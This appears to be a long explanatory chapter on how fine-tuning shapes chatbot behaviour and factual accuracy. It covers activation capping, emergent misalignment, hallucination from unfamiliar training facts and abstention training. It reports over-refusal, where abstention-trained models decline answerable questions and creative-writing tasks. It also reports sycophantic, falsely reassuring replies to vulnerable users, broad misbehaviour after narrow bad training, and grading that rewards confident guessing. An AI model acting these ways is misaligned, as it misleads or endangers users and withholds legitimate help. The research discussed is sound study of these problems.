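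Moving along the axis does not in itself make a model's replies harmful. A model moved about as far from its usual character when playing an angel as when playing a demon, but it gave more harmful answers as the demon. Replies close to the usual character were very rarely harmful.

In the published conversations with vulnerable users, the models failed by agreeing too much, not by being rude. One user, whose family was worried, had come to believe the model was conscious, and the model assured the user that they were not losing touch with reality. Another user was withdrawing from other people, and the model promised to be with that user forever. Both replies are warm, so a reviewer who checked only for politeness might have approved them.

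Lu and colleagues tested a repair that keeps the model within its usual range while it writes. They call it activation capping, and its formula is

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the vector of activations at one layer, v is the axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the current position along the axis, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and the position is 2, the smaller of 2 − 5 = −3 and 0 is −3, so the software adds 3v and the position becomes 5. If the position is 7, the smaller of 7 − 5 = 2 and 0 is 0, so nothing changes.

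In two of the models, capping several layers at once reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that ask a model to play a character willing to help with harmful requests. The capped models did no worse on tests of general knowledge, maths, following instructions and emotional intelligence. When the researchers replayed the conversations with vulnerable users, the capped models were still supportive but encouraged contact with other people.

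Many of the harmful prompts still worked with capping, since between 65% and 89% had succeeded without it. The researchers chose the settings using the same tests, so the method may do less well on new prompts. The users were simulated, and none of the three models was among the most advanced. Capping also requires access to the model's activations. A team that controls only the demonstrations could add long conversations with distressed users, in which the assistant stays kind without agreeing to everything. The 30 dialogues added to LIMA suggest that a few such examples might help, but Lu and colleagues didn't test this.

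### Later fine-tuning

Further training can make a chatbot less polite even when the new examples are polite. Xu and colleagues saw this in a smaller bot that had learned during pretraining to change the subject. The classifier flagged only 0.05% of its replies to Reddit conversations, but the bot changed the subject far too often. Fine-tuning it on ordinary friendly conversations made it better to talk to but raised the share of flagged replies to 13.2%, close to the 15.9% for a bot pretrained without any safety measures.

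Mixing enough of the subject-changing examples into the fine-tuning data reduced the share to 0.2%, and the bot remained about as good at conversation. Similarly, in the chemistry experiment, a small proportion of the original safety dialogues restored good behaviour.

Bad examples can do more damage than unrelated ones, because a model trained on bad conduct in one narrow area can also behave badly in others. Betley and colleagues described this effect, called emergent misalignment, in 2025. Some questions bring out much worse answers than others. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for the reasons in the training process, the original model and the data.

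Researchers varied the learning schedule for one narrow set of examples to see whether a model could learn the task without the wider damage. They found no strong case of a model that fitted the examples equally well and behaved better elsewhere. This result covers only one set of examples, but it suggests that a team shouldn't expect to make bad data safe by adjusting the training settings.

Zhang and colleagues could predict, to some extent, how well-behaved a model's answer to a test question would be after narrow training, using only the original model's activations as it processed the question. They also compared activations before and after the training. The changes on the training prompts were moderately to highly similar to those on the test questions, which would be expected if the model had learned a general change in conduct along with the narrow task.

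Lu and colleagues point to a possible way of catching this early. Earlier research on persona vectors used directions in a model's activations, each matching a trait such as sycophancy, to detect when fine-tuning had shifted the model's character. It also proposed steering the model during training to prevent these shifts. A team without access to activations can ask the model the same few dozen questions before and after each round of fine-tuning. Most of the questions should be unrelated to the new examples. For instance, a company that trains its chatbot on chemistry should also check how it answers the person with the broken CSV file.

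## Why good examples do not make answers true

Courteous, helpful answers can still be false. Checking the facts in the demonstrations may not prevent this, because training on a corpus can make the model give more false answers than before even if every fact in the corpus is correct.

### What the loss leaves out

During fine-tuning, the loss compares the model's probabilities with the words of a demonstration, and it doesn't depend on anything outside the text. Suppose four demonstrations each answer a question with a date, treated here as a single token. As in the three-token example, if the model gives the date probability p, the loss on it is −log p, and the update raises its score in proportion to 1 − p. The probabilities are invented.

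| Demonstrated date | Probability p | Loss | Push, 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, and the model knows it | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Correct, but the model doesn't know it | 0.02 | 3.9 | 0.98 |
| Wrong, because the writer made a slip | 0.02 | 3.9 | 0.98 |
| Wrong, but a common mistake that the model shares | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

Training adjusts the model almost ten times as strongly towards a date it hasn't learned as towards one it has. The two middle rows have the same numbers, although one date is true and the other false.

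Training hard enough on a demonstrated birthday could teach the model the date, but the model can lower its loss more easily by no longer saying "I don't know". Suppose that when it doesn't know someone's birthday, it says "I don't know" 60% of the time and spreads the other 40% evenly over 365 days. Each day has a probability of about 0.11%, so the loss on the demonstrated birthday is 6.8. If the model stops saying "I don't know", each day rises to 0.27% and the loss falls to 5.9. The same change lowers the loss on every unfamiliar birthday in the corpus without teaching the model any of them. When a user asks about someone else whose birthday the model doesn't know, it will always name a day and be right about once in 365 times.

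A person who writes a demonstration containing a date has good reason to state it plainly, because she knows it or has looked it up. The model can learn to state dates just as plainly without having such a reason. More demonstrations won't fix this, since even a large corpus covers a tiny part of what users ask about.

### Sorting facts into known and unknown

Researchers had suspected for years that unfamiliar facts in demonstrations teach a model to make things up. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this on PaLM 2-S, a Google base model. They used a public database, Wikidata, to generate short questions about 12 kinds of fact, such as a person's birthplace or a singer's record label.

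First they had to find out what the model already knew. They put each question to it with ten different prompts, each containing four solved questions of the same kind. For each prompt they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 more that the software picked with some randomness. That made 170 answers per question, which they used to sort the facts into four groups:

| Group | How the base model answered | Example | Share of training questions |
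|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Most probable answer correct with all ten prompts | Who founded Science of Mind? | 24% |
| Maybe known | Most probable answer correct with some prompts | What is the capital of Toledo District? | 25% |
| Weakly known | Correct only among the randomly picked answers | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? | 17% |
| Unknown | Never correct | Where is Benedict located? | 34% |

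The shares are calculated from the number of questions in each group. The sorting seems reliable, because even after fine-tuning, the models correctly answered at most 3.2% of the unknown test questions.

Gekhman and colleagues then built training sets of 6,142 questions with correct answers, varying only the proportion of unknown facts. No person, place or answer from the test appeared in training, so the model could only answer test questions from what it had learned in pretraining. They trained the model for 50 passes through each set, enough for it to learn every example, and measured accuracy after each pass.

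### Learning the unknown facts

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its test accuracy peaked after five to ten passes, when it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. After that, accuracy fell as the model learned the rest.

Removing the unknown examples barely changed peak accuracy. After 50 passes through the training data, removing them made a large difference, which grew with the share of unknown examples. So the unknown examples did little harm before the model learned them.

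Gekhman and colleagues summarised the pattern in an equation:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the fraction of the training set made up of known examples the model has learned so far, and U is the same fraction for unknown examples. Suppose half the set is unknown. When the model has learned all the known examples and a tenth of the unknown ones, K is 0.5 and U is 0.05, so the predicted accuracy is 40.1%. When it has learned everything, U is 0.5 and the predicted accuracy is 36.4%. The equation is only approximate. In the experiment with this mixture, accuracy fell slightly more, from 43.0% to 38.8%.

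The model also got worse at seven kinds of fact that were absent from training. Both effects were in the same direction for these facts but weaker, at 3.2 instead of 7.3 and 3.0 instead of 8.3. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are located made the model worse at naming an organisation's founder.

Training sets drawn from a single group show most clearly what the model lost:

| Training set | Accuracy at the best point | Accuracy after 50 passes | Accuracy on highly known facts after 50 passes |
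|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known only | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known only | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known only | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Unknown only | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |

The bottom row shows facts that the model answered correctly with every prompt before training. It got almost half of these wrong after training on 6,142 other true facts. The best training set consisted of facts the model had answered correctly with only some prompts. Training on these seems to have taught it to retrieve facts it recalled unreliably, while training on the easiest facts did not. Gekhman and colleagues take this as evidence against the strongest version of the superficial alignment hypothesis, because the choice of facts affected more than the style of the answers.

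### How far the experiment reaches

The experiment used one model and one-line answers, and 50 passes is far more than most teams make. Stopping when factual accuracy peaks would avoid most of the harm, but teams often choose the stopping point by another measure. Ouyang and colleagues made 16 passes through InstructGPT's demonstrations. The loss on unseen replies began to rise after the first pass, but people's ratings kept improving. Those ratings may not peak at the same time as factual accuracy.

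A fall in accuracy also doesn't show whether the model has forgotten a fact or still stores it but no longer retrieves it. Gekhman and colleagues count both as hallucinations, because the user gets a false answer either way. Their accuracy figures don't measure whether the model also became more confident, which is the other part of the suspicion.

In an experiment by Kang and colleagues, a fine-tuned model's answers to unfamiliar questions resembled the replies that its training data had paired with unfamiliar questions. If those replies were confident, the model would presumably answer confidently too. Sheng-Chieh Lin and colleagues compared two sets of generated demonstrations. A base model wrote one set from its own knowledge and the other with the help of retrieved documents. Training on the replies written with documents produced the less factual model, even though looking things up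 would normally make a reply more accurate.

### How a model overwrites what it knows

Two studies from 2025 used invented people, so the researchers controlled everything a model read about them. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on generated biographies. Each person had a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthplace, a university and an employer. The standard model had only 44 million weights, not counting those that represent its vocabulary.

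The researchers compared each model with a baseline that uses the true frequency of each birthplace but no information about individuals. If there were 200 equally common cities, the baseline would give each a probability of 1/200, and its loss would be log 200, or about 5.3. A model with a lower loss than the baseline has learned something about particular people, while a higher loss means that the model gives too much probability to the wrong cities.

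The models matched the ideal guesser almost at once, then stopped improving for a period that grew roughly in proportion to the number of people. They began to learn who was born where only after this period, and at the same time they started to make confident mistakes about people who were not in the training data, although they were less confident about these people than about the ones they had learned. Every biography was accurate, so errors in the data can't explain the mistakes.

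Zucchet and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on new people. Within a few hundred updates, the models lost much of what they knew about the original people and had learned very little about the new ones. They lost more when there were more new people. With longer training, the models began to learn the new facts. Mixing in biographies of the original people helped the models recover but didn't prevent the initial collapse. Fine-tuning on only a selection of the original people caused no such damage, which agrees with Gekhman's finding that known facts are safe to train on.

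The collapse probably happened because new associations overwrote old ones in the feed-forward networks, the parts of a language model's layers that seem to store many of its facts. Attention, which determines how much each token draws on earlier ones, hardly changed during the collapse, and the researchers reproduced the main pattern in a tiny network without attention. These models were trained only on biographies, and a large chatbot may have more room to keep old and new facts apart.

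### Why one unfamiliar subject can do more harm

A corpus might contain only a few unfamiliar facts, all about the same kind of thing. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found that this concentration matters more than the overall share of unfamiliar facts.

The Biography-Reasoning data set describes 3,000 invented people by birth year, death year, degree subject and university. Researchers first taught Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, about 2,000 of them in the pretraining format. They set aside half of these people for testing and fine-tuned one copy of the model on questions about the other 1,000. For four more copies, they replaced all the questions of one type, such as those about universities, with questions about people the model had never read about.

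These averages over the four copies are calculated from the published results:

| Test questions | All training facts familiar | One type entirely unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| The same type as the unfamiliar facts | 54% correct | 25% correct |
| The other three types | 54% correct | 53% correct |
| Real-world facts from Wikidata | 20% correct | 16% correct |

The other three types barely suffered, probably because the model was still practising them with familiar people. The real-world questions had no such protection.

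The researchers next varied the proportion of unfamiliar facts within one type of question, either keeping or deleting the familiar questions of that type. For a type with 1,000 questions, such as universities, a 5% share means 50 questions about unfamiliar universities, with or without the 950 about familiar ones. When the familiar questions were kept, accuracy declined gently until unfamiliar facts dominated, but when they were deleted, errors were severe even with very few unfamiliar facts.

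Deleting the familiar questions also gave the model less practice with that type of question, which might explain part of the difference, but the result still suggests a risk that counting unfamiliar facts across the whole corpus would not reveal. Suppose a company adds 50 questions about its new products to 10,000 ordinary dialogues. The new facts appear in only half a percent of the corpus, but those 50 questions may be its only examples about products, and the model may start to invent answers about every other product too.

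The errors spread mainly through similar wording. In another set of experiments, the researchers trained the model on a reasoning task about unfamiliar people, then tested it on familiar people, using the original wording and variations of it. Accuracy fell by 25.6% with the original wording, by 18.8% when the question used nearly the same words and had the same meaning, and by 16.6% when it used nearly the same words but meant something else. It fell by only 6.7% when the meaning was the same but the words were different.

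Dang and colleagues explain the errors differently from Zucchet and colleagues. They found that training on unfamiliar facts reduced the model's attention to the name in the question, so it relied more on the surrounding words. When they added a penalty to keep attention close to its original state, the model made fewer errors on the affected type and on the real-world questions. The penalty slightly lowered accuracy when all the facts were familiar, so attention normally has to change a little for the model to learn the task well.

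The two groups may disagree because they used different models. One trained tiny networks on biographies alone, while the other fine-tuned a general model to answer questions. The penalty experiment is good evidence that attention contributes in the second case, but it doesn't rule out that overwriting does too. Dang and colleagues got similar results when they repeated their main tests on real facts and on several other models with up to 32 billion weights.

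### InstructGPT's mixed results

Despite the results of experiments like these, InstructGPT made up less than GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues measured this in two ways. The first used tasks, such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the user's text. Labellers found invented information in 41% of GPT-3's answers and 21% of InstructGPT's.

The second measure was TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The paper's introduction reports that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, while its results section calls the improvement "small but significant". Both descriptions can be right if GPT-3's rate was low. A rise from 10% to 20%, for example, doubles the rate but adds only ten percentage points. The smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion weights, did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model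 of the same size.

The two measures test different abilities. A model summarising a page is given all the facts and only has to keep to them, which example dialogues can teach. Answering TruthfulQA questions requires knowledge that the prompt doesn't supply, including which popular beliefs are wrong.

TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as truthful, so a model that gives this reply to every question would get a perfect truthfulness score without providing any information. When a prompt told the models to use that phrase if they were unsure, InstructGPT tended to answer cautiously, while GPT-3 was more likely to state something false. This caution would raise InstructGPT's score for truthfulness alone, but not its score for answers that are both truthful and informative.

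The 21% also reflects demonstrations and reinforcement learning together, so it doesn't show what the demonstrations achieved alone. The final-layer study of the smallest Llama 2 gives a rough idea for a different model. In that study, training on LIMA's demonstrations produced only about a quarter of the official chat version's gain in truthful and informative answers. The chat version had different training data as well as more kinds of training, so we can't attribute the whole difference to reinforcement learning.

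Ouyang and colleagues caution that neither measure directly tests honesty, because that would require comparing a model's answers with what it believes, and they had no way to read its beliefs. They also report that the finished model still made up facts, accepted false premises and gave long, hedging answers to simple questions, so a model that hedges unnecessarily can evidently still be confident when it is wrong.

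### Why a base model makes things up

Some false answers come from pretraining and would occur whatever the example dialogues contained. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argued that a good text predictor should be expected to hallucinate even if its training data contains no factual errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended this argument to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know".

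"Why Language Models Hallucinate" compares writing a correct answer with the easier task of deciding whether a given answer is valid. Suppose a question about a birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know". Any language model can be used to classify these answers by accepting those it gives a probability above 1/364 and rejecting the rest. The test consists of half valid answers from the training data and half wrong answers chosen at random.

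The classifier can make two kinds of mistake, and both imply that the model writes wrong answers:

1. It may accept wrong answers. Each of these has a probability above 1/364, so if the classifier accepts a third of the 364, the model gives wrong answers more than a third of the time.
2. It may reject valid answers. Suppose 10% of the answers in the training data fall into the rejected group. If the model's probabilities match the data well, about 10% of its own answers fall there too. The valid ones among them can account for at most 2/364, so almost all the rest are wrong.

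Adding the two together gives the bound

error rate ≥ 2 × m − v/w − δ

Here m is the classifier's error rate, v is the largest number of valid answers to any question, and w is the smallest number of wrong ones. The last term, δ, is the difference between the share of training answers the classifier accepts and the share of the model's own answers it accepts. If m is 20%, the model's error rate is at least 39% minus δ.

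Pretraining tends to make δ small. If the model put too much or too little probability on the accepted answers as a group, scaling that probability up or down would lower the loss, so training would make that adjustment. A model with a small δ is calibrated in this respect. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but less so after reinforcement learning.

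Birthdays are an extreme case because no pattern connects them to names. Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate for such arbitrary facts depends on the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. The reasoning comes from a method associated with Alan Turing for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. If many cases appear only once in the sample, many others probably don't appear at all.

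The exact bound has further terms. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of facts seen once and N is the number of training examples. With s at 20% and a billion examples, the guaranteed minimum is about 19%, before subtracting δ. With a million examples it is under 8%, and with 10,000 the formula guarantees nothing. The theorem is therefore informative about pretraining, and has little to say about a dialogue corpus of ordinary size.

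### Objections to the proof

In the proof, a reply is an error if it contains even one plausible falsehood. A 500-word explanation with one wrong year counts the same as an entirely invented biography, so the error rate is little help in judging how badly an answer would mislead someone. The result for arbitrary facts also assumes that the facts are independent of each other. Much of what people ask about has patterns that a model can learn, such as how a library names its functions, and for those questions the share of one-off facts would be a poor guide to the error rate.

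Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is not inevitable, though some researchers conclude from results of this type that it is. A program that answered only from a stored list and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. Pretraining doesn't produce such a program because it would predict ordinary text very poorly. Other theorists they cite have found that a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid text or be unable to produce some valid text. A finished chatbot doesn't have to match the distribution of web text, so these proofs leave open how far later training could reduce its errors.

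### How grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues also propose a reason why hallucinations survive later training. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and one, WildBench, gave partial credit.

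They propose telling the model in each question to answer only if it is more than t confident, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, and for t = 0.9 it is 9. For t = 0.75 the formula gives 3, although the paper's text says 2.

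Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 out of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others. It can either guess at those 40 or say that it doesn't know:

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Expected score if it guesses | Score if it admits ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 60 |
| 1 | 28 | 60 |
| 3 | −44 | 60 |

If the scoring doesn't penalize false statements, the model that makes 36 of them scores higher. A developer who picks the version with the highest score will therefore pick the one that presents guesses as facts. Reinforcement learning with the same scoring would directly strengthen this tendency.

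The arithmetic is correct, but the claim that this scoring makes hallucinations persist is an argument about incentives, which Kalai and colleagues don't test by training two models under different scoring rules. Public tests also don't determine everything a developer does. Reflection included examples of admitting ignorance in Beam's corpus and discarded replies that contained guesses, even though such choices can lower test scores. In the experiments with unfamiliar facts, supervised fine-tuning alone produced false answers, although nobody scores the model's guesses in that kind of training.

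Their proposal also depends on how well a model can estimate its own chance of being right. If reinforcement learning has made its probabilities less reliable, answers given under a stated threshold of 75% may not be right 75% of the time.

### Tracing an error to its source

The different causes call for different repairs, so it helps to know which one is at work:

| Error | Main source |
|---|---|
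| A wrong birthday for an obscure person | Pretraining, where the fact appeared once or never |
| A popular misconception | Pretraining, where many pages repeat it |
| A miscount of the letters in a word | The model's design, since it reads tokens and not letters |
| A false statement copied from a demonstration | The dialogues |
| A wrong answer to a question the base model could answer | Often fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts |
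| A confident guess where the model could have admitted ignorance | Pretraining, then dialogues or scoring that never reward the admission |

Later training can correct some errors from pretraining. Kalai and colleagues note that it reduces misconceptions and conspiracy theories, where the correct information is probably also somewhere in the pretraining data. It can also improve letter counting. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate attempts. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. But writing out reasoning cannot supply a fact such as a person's birthday if it was missing from the training data.

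A team with access to its chatbot's base model can use Gekhman's sorting method to investigate a false answer. The team asks the base model the same question several times, each time after showing it a few solved questions of the same kind. If the base model never answers correctly, it probably lacked the knowledge before it was trained on any dialogues. If it usually answers correctly but the chatbot doesn't, later training caused the error, and the team should look for unfamiliar facts in demonstrations with similar wording.

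## Reducing invented facts

A team can look for unfamiliar facts before training as well as after it. The base model already exists when the team writes its demonstrations, so the team can ask it each factual question and compare its answers with the demonstrated one.

### Asking the model first

Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, had a model answer each question ten times and treated the question as known if the share of correct answers reached a chosen threshold. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, also tried a measure that needs no answer key, the entropy of ten sampled answers:

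u = −Σ p(a) × ln p(a)

Here p(a) is the share of samples that give answer a. The entropy is 0 when all ten samples agree and about 2.3 when all ten differ.

The questions in the following illustration are real, but the results and thresholds are invented. The team keeps a demonstration if at least three samples are correct, and takes the fact out of the reply if only one or two are. If none is correct, the team replaces the reply with an admission of ignorance when the entropy is above 1, and otherwise drops the demonstration.

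| Question | Correct samples | Entropy | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which Python module reads CSV files? | 10 | 0 | Keep |
| Which Python version added the match statement? | 5 | 1.03 | Keep |
| Which Python version added the csv module? | 1 | 1.70 | Rewrite without the version number |
| Who wrote the proposal for the csv module? | 0 | 2.30 | Replace with "I don't know" |
| What is Python named after? | 0 (all ten say the snake) | 0 | Drop |

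The team keeps the second row because facts the model recalls unreliably made the best training set in the experiments by Gekhman and colleagues. The last row shows why the team needs both measures. If it used only entropy, it would count the snake as something the model knows, and if it used only the number of correct samples, it would demonstrate "I don't know" where the model shows no sign of doubt. If the team wants the chatbot to get this answer right, it can add the true origin to documents the model trains on before fine-tuning.

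Ten samples are only a rough test of whether a model knows an answer, because a model that gets a question right one time in five will still fail all ten attempts about 11% of the time. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) drew 256 samples and counted a question as unknown only if every answer was wrong. Under that rule, a lucky guess can make an unknown answer look known. A model that guesses a birthday at random would name the right day at least once in 256 attempts about half the time.

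### Replies that contain many facts

A demonstration about the history of coffee may contain 20 facts, of which the model knows 15. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, developed a method for such replies called Recall Rewrite:

1. A helper model splits the reply into single claims and sets aside those that need no factual knowledge.
2. It writes five differently worded questions about each remaining claim.
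3. The base model answers each question twice.
4. A claim counts as known if at least two questions get an answer that confirms it and no more than two get an answer that contradicts it.
5. The helper model rewrites the reply without the unknown claims, or turns it into a refusal if too little is left.

They applied this to 3,468 demonstrations written by volunteers and found that the small base model Qwen3-4B had already learned 79.4% of the factual claims in them. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on different versions of the replies. Each copy wrote on 500 people and 500 other subjects, and software checked its claims against Wikipedia or web search results.

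| Replies used in training | Biographies refused | Claims supported, biographies | Other subjects refused | Claims supported, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 36.0% | 2 | 76.6% |
| Base model's own | 6 | 34.0% | 6 | 73.0% |
| Base model's own, checked against Wikipedia | 6 | 42.3% | 1 | 80.1% |
| Original, without claims the model found improbable | 3 | 45.1% | 0 | 81.2% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 56.2% | 55 | 84.2% |

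Recall Rewrite's answers were the most accurate, but it also produced by far the most refusals. The number of supported claims in the biographies fell by about half, from 5,061 to 2,561. FActScore, a common accuracy score, rose from 34.1 to 76.4 on the biographies, but about 50 of those 76 points came from refusals, which this version of the score counts as perfectly accurate.

Most refusals were appropriate because they concerned people about whom the ordinary model made things up. But the model also refused 30 of 541 prompts on an instruction-following test, and most of those 30 were creative-writing tasks. The method needs ten answers from the base model for every claim, plus the helper model's work. Becker and colleagues consider it more useful for diagnosis than for preparing a large corpus.

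### Demonstrating "I don't know"

Removing unfamiliar facts doesn't show a model what to do when a user asks about one, so developers add examples of abstention, in which the assistant says it doesn't know instead of guessing.

In 2023 Zhang and colleagues asked a model each training question once, then added "I am sure" to the demonstrated answer if the model had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. Models trained on these answers declined 87% to 99% of questions that contradicted common sense or mentioned made-up concepts, compared with 1% to 35% for models with ordinary fine-tuning. But these test sets contained only unanswerable questions, so a model that declined everything would have scored 100%. The main version of the method also kept the correct answer before "I am unsure", so the model still trained on answers it had failed to give.

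Yang and colleagues took 8,000 trivia questions and replaced the answers with an apology wherever the model could not answer correctly. In one variant, the remaining answers also stated a level of confidence, such as "about 90%". They reported a marked gain in honesty with little loss of helpfulness. They also proposed measuring excessive caution as the percentage of the original model's correctly answered questions that the trained model declines.

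Later work found that this share can be large. In *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) report that abstention examples lowered accuracy from 45.05% to 28.57% on one set of trivia questions and from 24.65% to 15.93% on a set of real search queries. They give two causes. First, the model may happen to answer one question correctly and fail on a very similar one. The training examples then pair the first with an answer and the second with "I don't know", and the model has no way to distinguish them. Second, fine-tuning itself improves recall. After brief training on well-known facts alone, a model improved on 69% of the multiple-choice questions where it had given the right answer a probability below one half. Abstention examples chosen before that training would have taught the model to decline some questions it had become able to answer.

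To fix this, they do that brief training first and then test the model again. They use "I don't know" only for questions where the model has not improved, choosing those where its sampled answers vary most.

Wei and colleagues measured the same trade-off with questions that the model had failed in all 256 attempts. Across four sets of questions, the "I don't know" examples cut Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers from 61.4% to 11.3%, but its correct answers also fell, from 22.7% to 9.8%. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) includes a two-pass test that helps detect this problem. The model may decline questions in the first pass but must answer them in the second. If many of those answers are correct, the model has been declining questions it could answer.

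The rest of the corpus also affects how well abstention examples work. Becker and colleagues compared three training sets, each with 302 refusals and 1,777 answers, that differed only in how many of the facts in the answers the base model knew. When the base model knew all of them, the trained model declined to write 214 of the 500 biographies. When it knew half, the trained model declined 13, and when it knew none, 4. So a few hundred refusals may have little effect if the other demonstrations contain facts the base model doesn't know.

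Zhang and colleagues concluded that abstention is a skill that carries over to new tasks, but *Rejection Improves Reliability* (2024) reports that fine-tuning on honest examples often generalised poorly. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When the researchers left that instruction out of every test prompt, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions dropped to zero. They recommend keeping the instruction in the system prompt.

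The order of training can matter too. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) trained models to refuse dangerous requests in one round and to admit ignorance in another. The models gave substantially fewer correct answers when the safety round came first, but they kept their knowledge and still learned both kinds of refusal when it came second.

### Replies in the model's own words

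If unfamiliar facts in the example replies lead a chatbot to invent facts, a team could have the base model write the factual examples itself. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried this in *FLAME*. They had found that, for biographies, training a model on replies written with retrieved documents made it less accurate than training it on its own replies.

For general use, the researchers first had a model sort 3,200 human-written demonstrations by whether the prompt called for facts. They kept the human replies to prompts that didn't, such as a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon. For prompts that did, such as "Give me a brief history of coffee", they used ten replies per prompt that the base model wrote after seeing five similar demonstrations. Fine-tuning Llama 2 70B on this mixture reduced false statements from 26.8 to 19.5 per biography, while true ones fell only from 21.1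 to 19.9. A judging model rated its general replies about as good as before.

Two years later, Becker and colleagues found no such benefit: in their table above, the model trained on its own replies did slightly worse than the one trained on the originals. Training a base model on its own replies may reinforce the false statements in them. Checking the replies against Wikipedia helped, which supports this explanation. Becker's model was also much smaller than Llama 2 70B and probably made more mistakes for training to reinforce. A team that wants to use this method should therefore check the generated replies, although doing so removes much of the saving.

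### Forgetting known facts

A company may need its chatbot to learn new facts, such as the details of its own products. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to add facts without damaging the model's existing knowledge. They treat this damage as forgetting. In their study, a wrong answer counts as a hallucination if the model answered the same question correctly before fine-tuning.

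They trained the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it knew well and 8,000 it didn't know, then tested it on other well-known facts. Accuracy peaked early at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. Gekhman and colleagues found the same pattern in their experiments.

At least three explanations were possible. Training might teach the model to answer whether or not it knows, new facts might use up limited space, or new facts might disturb old ones that the model represents in a similar way. To distinguish between these explanations, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each to a country. Some names combined parts of real ones, such as Bergadena (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others were random codes, such as Loc_fcfb46ee.

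The model learned both the name-like places and the codes completely. A million name-like places reduced accuracy on known facts by 39 points, but codes never reduced it by more than 4 points, even with a million of them. If the model had run out of space or learned to answer regardless of what it knew, the codes should have done similar harm.

The researchers also tested mixtures, made by replacing one or two pieces of each name with pieces of a code. With 10,000 places, the loss was 2.1 points for pure codes, 3.8 and 7.2 for the mixtures, and 10.3 for full names. The loss rose with the names' similarity to real cities inside the base model, which the researchers had measured before fine-tuning.

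Their explanation treats the model's knowledge as one store that links each name to an answer. Learning that the new place j is in country a changes the score of any answer y for an old place h by

Δs = η × ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ × ⟨k_j, k_h⟩

Here η is the learning rate, and k_j and k_h are the model's internal representations of the two names. The vectors u_y and u_a are the output directions that favour answer y and the new answer a, and ū is the average direction over what the model had predicted. The last factor measures how similar the names are. Bergadena resembles Milan, so training the model to place Bergadena in Greece also shifts its answer for Milan towards Greece. Training on a code produces an equally strong update, but the code is not very similar to Milan, so the answer for Milan changes little. The formula predicts which facts the model is most likely to forget, but not how many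 it will forget.

This is consistent with Zucchet and colleagues' view that new associations overwrite old ones. It also indicates that the damage is greater when the new names resemble existing ones, which is a problem for companies because product names usually resemble each other.

### Self-distillation and freezing

Kaplan and colleagues tested two remedies. In self-distillation, they trained the model on known facts for one pass and saved a copy. They then trained on all the facts, with a penalty for moving away from the copy:

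L = L_task + λ × L_distill

L_task is the usual loss. L_distill measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from the saved copy's on the same text. λ, which they set to 1, controls the strength of the penalty.

The other remedy is to freeze some of the weights so that training changes only the rest. The researchers tried this separately for attention and for the feed-forward networks.

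| Training of Qwen2.5-1.5B | New facts learned | Known facts still correct |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward networks only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All weights, with self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| All weights, no new facts in the data | – | 95.8% |

With self-distillation, the model kept most of the old facts and still learned nearly all the new ones. Penalising changes to the weights worked much less well, leaving 80% to 83% of known facts correct. Training only the attention weights protected old facts because the model hardly learned any new ones, so this method suits a team that wants to change only a chatbot's manner.

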